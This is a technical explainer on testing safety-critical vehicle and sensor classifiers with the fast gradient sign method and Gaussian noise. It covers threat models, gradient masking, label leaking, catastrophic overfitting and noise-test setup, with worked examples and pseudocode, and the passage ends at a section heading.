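# Fast gradient sign and Gaussian sensor-drift tests of safety-critical classifiers

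## The two tests and the claim they are used to support

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. In a car or a drone, the input might be a camera frame or a row of sensor readings, and the classes might be just "obstacle" and "clear". Before such a program controls steering or braking, someone has to test whether it still gives the right answer when its input is slightly distorted.

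Two common tests need little computation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every input feature by the same small amount, choosing for each feature the direction that locally makes the classifier do worse. The Gaussian noise test adds random errors from a normal distribution, which engineers sometimes present as a model of sensor drift. Developers cite the resulting accuracy figures as evidence that the classifier is robust or resilient. Whether the figures support that claim depends on details that short reports tend to omit.

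### An invented report

Suppose a team has built an obstacle classifier for a vehicle, runs it on 10,000 test inputs and publishes these results:

| Test | Setting | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | none | 9,600 | 96% |
| FGSM | ε = 0.05 | 9,100 | 91% |
| "Gaussian sensor drift" | σ = 0.1 | 9,500 | 95% |

The team concludes that the classifier is resilient. The team, classifier and numbers are invented, but the example resembles published studies. Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022), in *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, ran the same two tests on safety monitors for artificial pancreas systems, which dose insulin automatically, and described the work as assessing resilience. The invented settings fall within the ranges they tested (ε from 0.01 to 0.2, σ from 0.1 to 1.0 standard deviations). *Empirical Analysis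 of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026), a study of phishing and network-intrusion detectors, likewise describes accuracy under attack as "moderate resilience".

### Scores, losses and gradients

Most classifiers compute a numerical score, then use it to choose a class. The margin is the distance between the score and the value at which the decision changes.

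A second invented example, simple enough to work by hand, is a linear model with 100 sensor channels. The model standardises each reading by subtracting the channel's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above the channel's average. Each channel has a weight of 0.1.

score = 0.1·x₁ + 0.1·x₂ + … + 0.1·x₁₀₀

The model reports an obstacle when the score is above 0. The example input contains a real obstacle and has a score of 1.0, so its hundred standardised readings add up to 10 and its margin is 1.0. (This is not the classifier in the invented report, which one should picture as a neural network with far messier arithmetic.)

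The loss measures how badly the model does on an input whose true class is known. Training adjusts the weights to reduce it. A common choice for a yes/no classifier is the logistic loss, which for a true obstacle with score s equals ln(1 + e⁻ˢ). This loss is about 0.31 at the example's score of 1.0, 0.69 at the decision point, and 1.31 at a score of −1.0.

The input gradient has one entry per input feature, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that feature alone rose slightly. It is computed with the weights held fixed, whereas training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, with the data held fixed. In the linear model every entry is about −0.027, so lowering any reading slightly raises the loss. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry and moves each channel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. All hundred signs are negative here, so it lowers every reading by ε.

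To use up this model's margin of 1.0 by changing a single channel, an attacker would have to lower that reading by ten standard deviations, which any plausibility check on the sensor should detect. Spreading the change over all the channels has the same effect while moving each one only slightly. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) gives the same explanation for why FGSM works on deep networks: they behave almost linearly in high-dimensional spaces, where many small, aligned changes add up to a large change in the output.

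### What the attacker may do, and what accuracy then means

The ε in the table is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any single input feature. Interpreting it requires knowing the scale of the inputs. An ε of 0.05 is a twentieth of a standard deviation on standardised channels, but about 13 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image whose pixels have been rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

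A budget is one part of a threat model, which states the goals, knowledge and abilities a test assumes the attacker has. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist on a threat model in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* because a claim of robustness without one is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. In the invented team's FGSM test, the attacker wants any wrong answer, knows the model's parameters and gradients (which makes this a white-box attack), and may change every feature of the input by up to ε.

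The attacker in this test can change all of a vehicle's sensor readings at once, but only slightly, which is an odd threat for a vehicle to face. Carlini and colleagues concede that threat models of this kind are highly limited and match real threats poorly. They defend them by arguing that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too, although a model that passes may still fail under those threats.

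They also give a reason to search for the worst case when nobody expects an attacker. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. Random testing can therefore hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails, but a deliberate search might find a failure.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the classifier gets right, 96% for the invented team. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under *every* perturbation the budget allows. Leaving the input unchanged is one of those perturbations, so the 400 clean errors also count against robust accuracy. There are too many other perturbations to try one by one. Even if each of 100 channels must move up or down by exactly ε, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations, and FGSM tries one of them per input.

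The 91% is therefore an upper bound on the invented classifier's robust accuracy at ε = 0.05. The FGSM result is compatible with a robust accuracy of 90% or of 20%.

*Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* reports that its phishing detector fell from about 91% accuracy to 30% under FGSM at ε = 0.3, but only to about 72% under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps within the same budget. The paper concludes that PGD "yields higher robustness", but an attack doesn't make a classifier robust. FGSM had already found allowed perturbations that made the detector misclassify most inputs, so robust accuracy was at most 30%. The 72% shows only that this run of PGD missed many perturbations that work.

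The 95% under noise is a different kind of quantity because it is an average over random draws. σ does not limit the size of the noise, since a normal distribution has no largest value. If both settings in the invented report use the same units, roughly 62% of the noise values at σ = 0.1 are larger in magnitude than the FGSM limit of 0.05.

### Noise, bias and drift

By calling its noise "sensor drift", the team conflated types of error that engineers distinguish. Random error varies unpredictably between readings, bias stays constant over the period considered, and drift changes slowly and persists from one reading to the next.

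These meanings are close to the official ones. JCGM, the joint committee behind the international vocabulary of metrology, describes random error as the part of the error that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, and defines an instrument's bias as the average of its repeated readings minus a reference value. Under JCGM's definition of *instrumental drift*, the cause must lie in the instrument itself, so a thermometer that reads higher because the room has warmed up is not drifting. According to the electrotechnical vocabulary's entry for *drift* (Electropedia, 2001), the change is also generally slow and may change direction.

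The noise fault in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) draws a separate Gaussian value for every affected channel at every time step, while the drift fault adds one offset and holds it across the whole input window. A constant offset is strictly a bias, but it is hard to distinguish from drift when the window is too short for the drift to change much. Either way, the error persists, so averaging successive readings leaves it unchanged, whereas averaging reduces independent noise.

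The invented team drew fresh noise for each reading. Its 95% is evidence about random error, and about drift it has none.

### Robustness and resilience

Robustness means keeping correct outputs under a stated set of perturbations. Resilience means keeping a system safe through a disturbance and restoring its function afterwards. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from the US standards agency's risk framework, makes much the same distinction. It defines robustness as maintaining performance under varied circumstances and resilience as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event.

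ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), the newest international standard on the subject, describes resilience as the capability to avoid, withstand and recover from adversity, and systems engineers such as Brtis, Cureton and colleagues use the same three aims in *System Resilience*. The invented team could reply that a classifier that keeps working under perturbation is withstanding something. The accuracy of one component on stored inputs is partial evidence for that one aim, but the definitions apply to a system and the capability it has to deliver, in this case driving without hitting things.

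A system can also have one of the two properties without the other. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes trained control policies that recover well from disturbed starting states but fail under constant observation noise, and others that cope with constant noise but cannot recover from an unusual state. Similarly, a vehicle with a mediocre classifier may be safe because it compares several frames and slows down when they disagree, while one with an excellent classifier may never return to normal driving after a two-second camera dropout.

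By this standard, Zhou and colleagues tested robustness, regardless of the term they used. They measured the F1 score, which combines missed hazards with false alarms, and the share of predictions that changed when they perturbed the input. The results are informative about robustness. In one of their two simulators, Gaussian noise cut the F1 score of a recurrent network by 36.8% and that of a simpler network by 9.1%. In one FGSM example, a monitor went from "unsafe" with 93.39% confidence to "safe" with 99.98% after a tiny change to its input. Neither measure covers what happens to the patient next or how the system recovers.

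### Why these two tests

Teams run these two tests mostly because they take so little work and compute. Each takes a few lines of code in any standard machine-learning library. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs one gradient calculation per input, which takes about as much compute as one forward and one backward pass through the network. Testing an input with a single draw of Gaussian noise needs only the forward pass. The hypothetical team could have finished both tests in an afternoon, with most of that time spent loading data.

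*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) calls FGSM the most widely used adversarial evaluation method in the literature. Zhou and colleagues justify Gaussian noise using the central limit theorem, under which the sum of many small independent errors tends towards a normal distribution, and point out that the statistics describing such noise are easy to measure. Ready-made tools also make Gaussian noise easy to apply. Awadid and Robert list several from the French research programme Confiance.ai in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*.

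Tests that need little computation do find real faults. A single FGSM step added roughly 1.0 to 1.5 metres to the average error of the trajectory predictors in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026). In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked the model that OpenPilot, a production driver-assistance system, uses to estimate the distance to the car ahead. When that car was within 20 metres, the average error was 0.30 metres under Gaussian noise, 18.34 metres under FGSM, and 34.45 metres under Auto-PGD, a stronger attack that takes many steps. Anyone who ran only the noise test would have missed the larger errors.

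On stop-sign detection, the order was reversed. A standard detection score (out of 100) was 70.49 under Gaussian noise, 72.65 under FGSM and 95.09 under Auto-PGD, so the attack with the strongest reputation did the least harm. Chen and colleagues treat FGSM as a tool for preliminary assessment, which seems about right. A failure under FGSM is a real failure, but a pass is much harder to interpret. Anyone reading a report like the invented one should start with three questions.

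1. What did the testers perturb? They may have altered raw sensor signals or the standardised numbers further down the line, all of the channels or a few, with errors that persist or errors drawn afresh each time. The size needs a unit as well.
2. How hard did the test search for failures? One gradient step per input is a very short search, and one random draw per input is hardly a search at all.
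3. What follows for the whole system? The invented team scored a classifier on 10,000 stored inputs, and at no point did a wrong answer make a vehicle brake late.

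## Running the fast gradient sign test and reading a pass

FGSM's single gradient calculation is enough when the loss is nearly linear around the input. Most misleading passes come from networks whose loss is not nearly linear there, or from mistakes in the set-up.

### Deriving the step

Write J(x) for the loss on an input x with its true label, and δ for the attacker's change to x. Close to x, the loss behaves roughly like a flat slope:

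J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + δ₁g₁ + δ₂g₂ + … + δₙgₙ

Here gᵢ is entry i of the input gradient, ∇ₓJ. The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. The terms don't interact, so the attacker can maximise each one separately. The most that δᵢgᵢ can reach is ε times the size of gᵢ, and it gets there when feature i moves by the full ε in the direction of gᵢ's sign. Doing this for every feature gives the FGSM formula:

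x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the method this way and gave it its name.

In the linear model with 100 channels and weights of 0.1, the step lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 10ε. The score starts at 1.0, so the decision changes at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.05 the score drops to 0.5 and the output is still "obstacle". At ε = 0.12 the score drops to −0.2 and the output is "clear".

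No perturbation within the budget raises this model's loss more than the FGSM perturbation does. The logistic loss rises whenever the score of a true obstacle falls, and no allowed change can lower the score by more than 10ε. The straight-line estimate of the loss is slightly off (at ε = 0.05 it predicts 0.45, and the true value is 0.47), but FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, which are the same everywhere in a linear two-class model. A pass at ε = 0.05 therefore proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer for that input.

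This guarantee no longer holds with a third class, even if the model is linear. Reducing the lead of "pedestrian" over "cyclist" may require different signs than reducing its lead over "clear road", and FGSM takes a single compromise direction. In a deep network, the gradient also changes between x and x', so signs that are right at x may be wrong halfway to x'. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that this would often not matter, because designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train.

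### The first results

The method worked on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. At ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues got a shallow softmax classifier (a linear model with ten classes) to misread 99.9% of the perturbed digits. A maxout network, a neural network made of piecewise linear units, misread 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Although this ε is a quarter of the pixel range, nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or no ink, and people can read the perturbed digits without difficulty.

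"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also describes a maxout network trained on clean and FGSM-perturbed digits together, with the perturbations recomputed as the network changed. This training reduced the error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. It was an early form of adversarial training, which remains one of the most reliable defences. For assessing a classifier in a vehicle, these results are mainly of historical interest, because the dataset is easy and the final test used the same attack as the training.

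### Setting up the test

There are many ways to get a meaningless FGSM figure, and most of them produce no error message.

The tester first chooses a loss and a label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for two classes is the logistic loss. For a two-class model, the choice of loss makes no difference in exact arithmetic, since any loss that rises as the true class's score falls gives the same signs. With more classes, it can matter a lot. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared seven objectives for a stronger attack and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst, which was cross-entropy.

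The original method uses the true class as the label, though there is a case for using the model's own prediction (see label leaking, below). The direction of the step is also worth checking. An attacker adds the step to raise the loss for the true class, or subtracts it to lower the loss for a chosen wrong class. A tester who reverses the sign in either case measures accuracy on inputs edited to be easier to classify.

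The next step is to choose ε, which should start from physical units. Goodfellow and colleagues tied it to the precision of the sensor. An 8-bit camera discards anything finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not respond to smaller changes. For a radar or a wheel-speed sensor, the natural starting point is the accuracy on the datasheet.

Using a single ε for different kinds of features rarely makes sense. Suppose the invented obstacle detector also receives three numbers from a radar: the range to the nearest object in metres, its bearing in radians, and a flag that equals 1 when the reading is valid.

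| Feature | ε = 0.05 on raw values | ε = 0.05 on standardised values |
|---|---|---|
| Range (standard deviation 20 m) | 5 cm | 1 m |
| Bearing (standard deviation 0.2 rad) | 0.05 rad, or 2 m sideways at 40 m | 0.01 rad, or 0.4 m sideways at 40 m |
| Valid flag (equal to 1 in 90% of the data) | 1 becomes 0.95 or 1.05 | 1 becomes 0.985 or 1.015 |

With raw values, the attacker can barely change the range but can move the object most of the way into the next lane. With standardised values, the attacker can change the range by a generous metre. Nobody would choose either column as a threat model, and the flag takes values that no radar produces. Giving each feature its own budget fixes this, and the derivation still works because it treats the features one at a time. The team might allow 0.2 m on range, 0.005 rad on bearing and no change to the flag.

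The figure also depends on where the code applies ε. Many image pipelines first rescale pixels to between 0 and 1, then standardise them with a standard deviation of roughly a quarter. An ε of 0.05 applied after the second step is only about 0.0125 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 3 of the 255 pixel steps instead of 13. The gradient signs are the same either way, so the only visible difference is a suspiciously good result. Goodfellow and colleagues avoided this ambiguity when they reported 87.15% error at ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They stated that their preprocessing left a standard deviation of about 0.5, which makes ε about a fifth of a standard deviation.

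After the step, the tester clips any value outside the valid range to the nearest valid one. Without clipping, the test would let the attacker use readings that the sensor cannot produce. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), for instance, clip every pixel to between 0 and 1 in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. If 20 of the linear model's hundred channels are already at the bottom of their range and can't go lower, ε = 0.05 lowers the score by 0.4 instead of 0.5. Rounding can also change the result, because a stored image holds whole numbers from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner note that rounding rarely affects FGSM at ε = 0.1. However, it erases any change smaller than half a pixel step.

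Yes/no and categorical features should stay out of the gradient step. For binary features, Carlini and colleagues suggest looking at attacks that limit how many features change, rather than how far each one moves. Three binary features have only eight combinations, so a tester can run FGSM on the continuous features under each plausible one. Missing sensor readings need similar care. Many pipelines replace them with a placeholder (often zero) and record the gap in a mask. The network may still have a gradient at the placeholder, and an attack that follows it alters readings that don't exist.

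The gradient should run back to the raw input, through any resizing, filtering and standardisation. Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking the defence end to end. If the tester differentiates only the network, the perturbed array may not correspond to any possible sensor reading, and the test skips a filter that might have removed the perturbation. Including the preprocessing can instead overstate robustness. A rounding step has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, which makes the whole gradient zero. The sign of zero is zero, so x' equals x, and the tester records clean accuracy as robust accuracy. Attackers get around this by using a differentiable approximation of the rounding step.

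In pseudocode, with one budget per feature:

```
logits = model(preprocess(x))         # x is the raw input; dropout off
loss   = cross_entropy(logits, label)
g      = gradient(loss, x)
x_adv  = x + eps * sign(g)            # eps is 0 for flags, masks and placeholders
x_adv  = clip(x_adv, low, high)       # valid range of each sensor
x_adv  = round_to_sensor_steps(x_adv)
```

Two quick checks catch many of the mistakes above. The first counts the inputs whose gradient is zero in every entry, and the second records the largest change each feature actually underwent, in physical units.

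### Reading failures and passes

If the set-up is sound, each failure is a specific input, within the budget and the sensor's range, that the classifier gets wrong. It is a counterexample to any claim of robustness at that ε, however crude the attack. The tester does have to confirm that the input is valid, because a range and closing speed that contradict each other, or a flag of 1.05, show little about the deployed system. The tester also has to confirm that the true class hasn't changed, because if the attack moves an object two metres sideways, the lane may really be clear.

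A pass covers only the one point FGSM tried. That point is the worst one for the linear model, but it may not be close to the worst for a network.

The tester should count an input as a pass only if the classifier gets both the clean and perturbed versions right, because the step can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. The invented team's classifier got 9,600 clean inputs right and 9,100 perturbed ones. If the step corrected 100 of the 400 clean errors, it must have turned 600 right answers wrong, not the 500 that the difference in totals suggests. The classifier would then have been right both times on only 9,000 inputs, and the upper bound on robust accuracy would be 90%, not 91%.

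FGSM also tests only perturbations at the full budget and skips smaller ones. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked an ordinary Inception v3, a Google image network, on ImageNet photographs. They used a close relative of FGSM that steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Accuracy was 27.2% at ε = 8 (out of 255) and 29.5% at ε = 16. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because the larger budget includes every perturbation in the smaller one, so the longer step had overshot some of the failures. It takes little compute to run five or six values of ε and count an input as a failure if the attack succeeds at any value up to the budget.

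A single-step attack is especially bad at forcing a specific wrong class. Against an undefended Inception v3, Carlini and Wagner found that FGSM could make the model misclassify every image they tried, but could force a randomly chosen wrong class on only 2% of them, regardless of ε. An attack that took many small steps forced the chosen class on 99%. This weakness doesn't matter for a detector with two classes, but it does for one with twenty, where confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist may be tolerable and confusing a pedestrian with a shadow isn't.

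### Gradient masking

Imagine a small network whose score for a true obstacle depends on the change u to one reading:

score = 1 + 2u − 60·max(0, u − 0.02)

At u = 0 the score rises with u, so FGSM lowers the reading. At u = −0.05 the score is 0.9 and the test records a pass, but at u = +0.05 the score is −0.7 and the car fails to detect the obstacle. The gradient at u = 0 is correct, but the kink that matters is at u = +0.02, in the opposite direction from the FGSM step. This is an example of gradient masking, in which damaging perturbations exist but the gradient doesn't point to them.

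Real networks can acquire this property through training. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a network trained on single-step attacks can reach a low training loss either by becoming robust or by developing a loss so sharply curved around each input that a single step fails to produce a harmful perturbation.

They found the second outcome in an Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on single-step attacks. It misclassified 22.0% of clean images and 26.6% under the single-step attack at ε = 16/256, which looks like excellent robustness. The error rose to 64.8% when they moved each image a small random distance before computing the gradient, keeping the total change within the same budget. This version still needs only one gradient calculation, but it caused more errors than an attack with two gradient steps (58.3%), so for this network a random first step worked better than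 one based on the gradient at the clean image.

The average gradient at the test images was larger than in an ordinary Inception v3 (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss had not become flat, but the gradient had almost nothing to do with the direction that a multi-step attack would take. Kurakin and colleagues had already tested such a network at ε = 16 and measured 73.9% accuracy under the single-step attack and 1.5% under the many-step version. Ordinary training gave 0.7% under the many-step attack, so adversarial training had barely improved accuracy against it.

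Tramèr and colleagues propose ensemble adversarial training as a remedy. It takes some of the training perturbations from other, fixed networks, so the network in training cannot influence how strong those perturbations are. The error rates below are for Inception v3, with ε = 16/256 for the attacks. A transferred attack is computed on a different network and then applied to Inception v3.

| Training | Clean images | Single-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
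|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Single-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Ensemble, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Ensemble, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

The network in the second row does best against the single-step attack but worse than both ensemble versions against transferred attacks, so choosing by the single-step column would mean picking a network that is weaker against transfer. The ensemble network that does worst against the single-step attack does best against transferred ones. None of these adversarially trained networks is robust to an attacker with full access, since the ensemble versions did about as badly as the second row against the random-start and many-step attacks.

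The second row can also help detect masked gradients. An attacker who can compute gradients on the target should do at least as much damage as one who borrows perturbations from another network. If the borrowed perturbations do more damage, the target's gradients are probably masked. A faint sign of this appeared as early as 2014, when Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained maxout network had 17.9% error on its own FGSM examples and 19.6% on examples computed from the original network.

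### Saturated losses

Gradients can also fail because of rounding. Multiplying every weight in the linear model by 200 doesn't change its decisions, and an ε just above 0.1 still turns the example obstacle into "clear". But the obstacle's score rises from 1 to 200, and the loss is so close to zero that a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds the gradient to exactly zero. FGSM then leaves the input unchanged, and the model passes at any ε.

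This happened to defensive distillation, a published defence that trains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier one. The scores are divided by a constant called the temperature during training but not in use, and the network ends up with far larger scores. With a temperature of 100, Carlini and Wagner measured an average total score size of 482, against 5.8 for an ordinary network. The defence's inventors had reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which use an objective that doesn't saturate, succeeded on every image.

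They traced FGSM's failure to gradients that were almost always zero. FGSM still failed after the obvious repair, dividing the scores by the temperature again before computing the loss, and they could not explain why. So a tester who finds and fixes zero gradients still can't assume that FGSM works.

### Label leaking

Sometimes a network is more accurate under attack than on clean images. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on FGSM images, then measured 76.6% accuracy on clean images and 88.7% on FGSM images at ε = 8. They called this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation and alters the image in a simple, predictable way, so a network trained on many such images can learn to infer the label from the perturbation.

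They recommend replacing the true label with the network's own prediction, or using a single-step attack that doesn't need the label. The first option changes the perturbation only for images that the network misclassifies, because its prediction for the others is already the true label. This removes the absurd 88.7% but leaves the learned pattern in place for the correctly classified images. Stepping towards the least likely class worked better in their experiments. A network that they trained and tested that way had 77.3% accuracy on clean images and 73.4% at ε = 8.

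The explanation may also be incomplete. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) describes the same effect when the attack never used true labels. It attributes this to the shape of the loss after single-step training: for some values of ε, moving along the FGSM direction lowers the loss. If so, label leaking is close to gradient masking. Either way, higher accuracy under attack than on clean data is a sign that the test has failed, and it should never be reported as a strength.

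### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can also collapse suddenly, a failure that Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255, then tested them with a strong PGD attack of 50 steps from each of ten random starting points.

| Starting point of the training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
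|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random point within the budget | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point within the budget | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point within the budget | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Clean accuracy doesn't show whether a network has collapsed, and the network with the highest clean accuracy in the table has no robustness. Wong and colleagues suggest that the collapsed networks were trained on too narrow a range of perturbations. When FGSM starts from the clean image, it moves each pixel up or down by exactly ε or leaves it unchanged, so the network learns to resist only those values. Consistent with this, the PGD perturbations that fooled collapsed networks tended to fall between the clean value and the edge of the budget.

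The middle rows show that FGSM can be a good training tool even if it is much too weak for testing. FGSM training with a random start came within about five percentage points of PGD training (50.69%) and took 12 minutes instead of 69.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse more closely in plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the training data, while the network continued to withstand FGSM. Most of the drop took only 75 batches, based on checkpoints every 25 batches. In a similar run, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% over the 100 batches in which robustness collapsed. The direction of the training attack had been close to that of a PGD attack but ended up unrelated to it.

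Pan also ran a three-step PGD attack during the collapse. Accuracy under this attack rose to 86%, while the ten-step attack broke the network. Wong and colleagues proposed checking for collapse with a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training data after each pass, which takes little compute. The check worked in their experiments, but Pan's result shows that a few extra steps don't guarantee that the tester will notice a collapse. One of Pan's collapsed networks even kept a high score against ten-step PGD on the validation images while its robustness on the test images disappeared.

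Researchers still disagree about the cause. Pan describes a sideways drift of the weights in directions that hardly affect the training loss. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the effect to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes the network as forgetting features that several classes share. Researchers agree on the symptom, which matters more to a tester than the cause. *SORA* (2026), for example, describes robustness to PGD dropping to 0% within a few passes while robustness to FGSM climbs rapidly. A tester who looked only at the FGSM figure would think the network had become much more robust.

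Training methods have improved a lot. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared over twenty fast methods under identical conditions on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The best single-step methods reached about 50% accuracy under attack, which matched the best PGD training in less than half the training time. Plain FGSM training reached 37.28%. It scored well above zero because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint that did best against ten-step PGD on held-out images, which can be one from before a collapse.

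The risk remains, though. One method in the benchmark averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs, so the same recipe can produce a robust network in one run and a useless one in another. Pan's fix resets the weights to their running average when robustness drops. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the fix, and none of four collapsed with it, but Pan calculates that four clean runs are still compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. A supplier's robustness figure should therefore come from the exact network that will go into the vehicle, and the supplier should say which attack it used in training.

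### FGSM as a screen

FGSM is still worth running. The PGD test that Wong and colleagues ran needs 500 gradient calculations per input, or five million for the invented team's 10,000 inputs. FGSM needs one per input, or 10,000 in total, so the team can run it on every new version of the classifier. A random start adds almost no computation. If a new version fails badly, the team knows there is a problem without waiting for the PGD results.

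The examples from each run are worth storing because they make a decent test of later versions of the classifier, one that doesn't depend on the new version's gradients. FGSM examples transfer between networks better than those from many-step attacks. When Kurakin and colleagues attacked one Inception v3 at ε = 16, 56% of the FGSM images that fooled it also fooled a second copy that they had trained separately, compared with 46% and 13% for their two many-step attacks. If a new version resists its own FGSM examples but fails on the stored ones, masking is the likely explanation.

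An FGSM regression check needs to flag both falls and sudden rises in accuracy. A fall means the new version has new failures. A sudden rise may be a real improvement or catastrophic overfitting, and only a stronger attack can distinguish the two.

Carlini and colleagues accept FGSM as one part of an evaluation but not as the only attack. They point out that it was designed to show that networks behave almost linearly, and that many defences withstand it almost perfectly. They also warn against testing only with the attack used in training, even if that attack is strong. Their advice seems right for safety work as well as for security, because every failure mode above makes the classifier look better than it is.

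The invented team's report leaves out how the team trained the classifier, and how much the 91% shows about robustness depends on that. If the training used FGSM examples, the figure is almost no evidence of robustness. If the training was ordinary and the inputs are camera images, a loss of only five points is suspicious, because Kurakin and colleagues' ordinary Inception v3 fell from 78.4% to 30.8% under a single step of 2/255. The team should check the units of its ε before accepting the result.

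## Testing with Gaussian noise

The last row of the invented report gives 95% accuracy under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. Gaussian noise models random sensor error reasonably well, but it is a much weaker test than FGSM because random errors in many channels mostly cancel out, while the errors FGSM adds all move the score in the same direction.

### Running the test

σ should match the sensor's measured noise. The tester can point the sensor at a scene that doesn't change, record for a few minutes and take the standard deviation of each channel. Noise often depends on conditions (a camera is noisier in the dark), so one recording in a bright laboratory isn't enough. Suppose the radar's range readings of a fixed scene have a standard deviation of 0.1 m. Range has a standard deviation of 20 m across the data, so the matching σ on standardised values is 0.005. The team's σ = 0.1 would then mean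 2 m of noise, twenty times what the radar produces.

Stored test inputs already contain the noise of the sensor that recorded them. The variances of independent errors add, so adding noise at the measured σ simulates a sensor with about 1.4 times the real noise. To simulate a sensor with twice the real noise, the tester adds noise at about 1.7 times the measured σ.

The test has to add noise where real noise enters the system, before any filtering or compression. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested an Inception v3 model that they had trained on noisy photographs. It classified 57% of very noisy images correctly when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% when they used a public copy of the same benchmark compressed as JPEG files. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions. If a vehicle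 compresses its video, the test should add the noise before compressing.

Clipping and rounding work as they do for FGSM, and flags and placeholders again stay unchanged. Clipping changes the noise, because a black pixel can get brighter but not darker. At σ = 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, black pixels brighten by 0.04 on average, so a dark image ends up lighter as well as noisier.

Testers also have to choose how many times to draw noise for each input. One draw on each of 10,000 inputs estimates the average accuracy to within about half a percentage point, but it shows very little about any single input. Ford and colleagues trained a network on noise up to σ = 0.1 and found that about 40% of test images still had an error rate of at least 1 in 1,000 at σ = 0.1, and a single draw will nearly always miss an error that rare.

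With many noise draws per input, the tester can report the share of inputs that stay correctly classified in nearly all of them, as well as the average across draws. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models, reports both figures. Under slight uniform noise, an ordinary image network kept 97.6% of its correct predictions on average, but only 89.8% of the inputs it had classified correctly stayed correct in at least 99% of draws. The remaining tenth, which the average does not reveal, are the inputs to examine.

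The test must use inputs that the network was not trained on. One of Ford and colleagues' networks, trained with noise at σ = 0.15, correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images but 77.5% of noisy test images.

Fixing the random seed and reporting it lets others repeat the test. It also lets the team apply the same noise to two versions of the classifier, so that a difference of 0.2 points between them isn't due to different noise draws. Repeating the test with a few more seeds shows how much the result varies.

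Finally, a single σ gives a single point, and a curve of accuracy against σ is far more useful. It should start at zero, include the measured noise and continue until accuracy is close to guessing. If the curve never falls, the noise probably isn't reaching the network. In pseudocode, with s as the measured noise of each channel:

```
for k in [0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, ...]:        # multiples of the measured noise
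    rng = generator(seed)                 # same draws for every model version
    for x, label in test_set:
        repeat draws_per_input times:
            x_noisy = clip(x + k * s * rng.normal(), low, high)
            record model(preprocess(x_noisy)) == label
    report mean accuracy, and share of inputs right in 99% of draws
```

### Why random noise does so little

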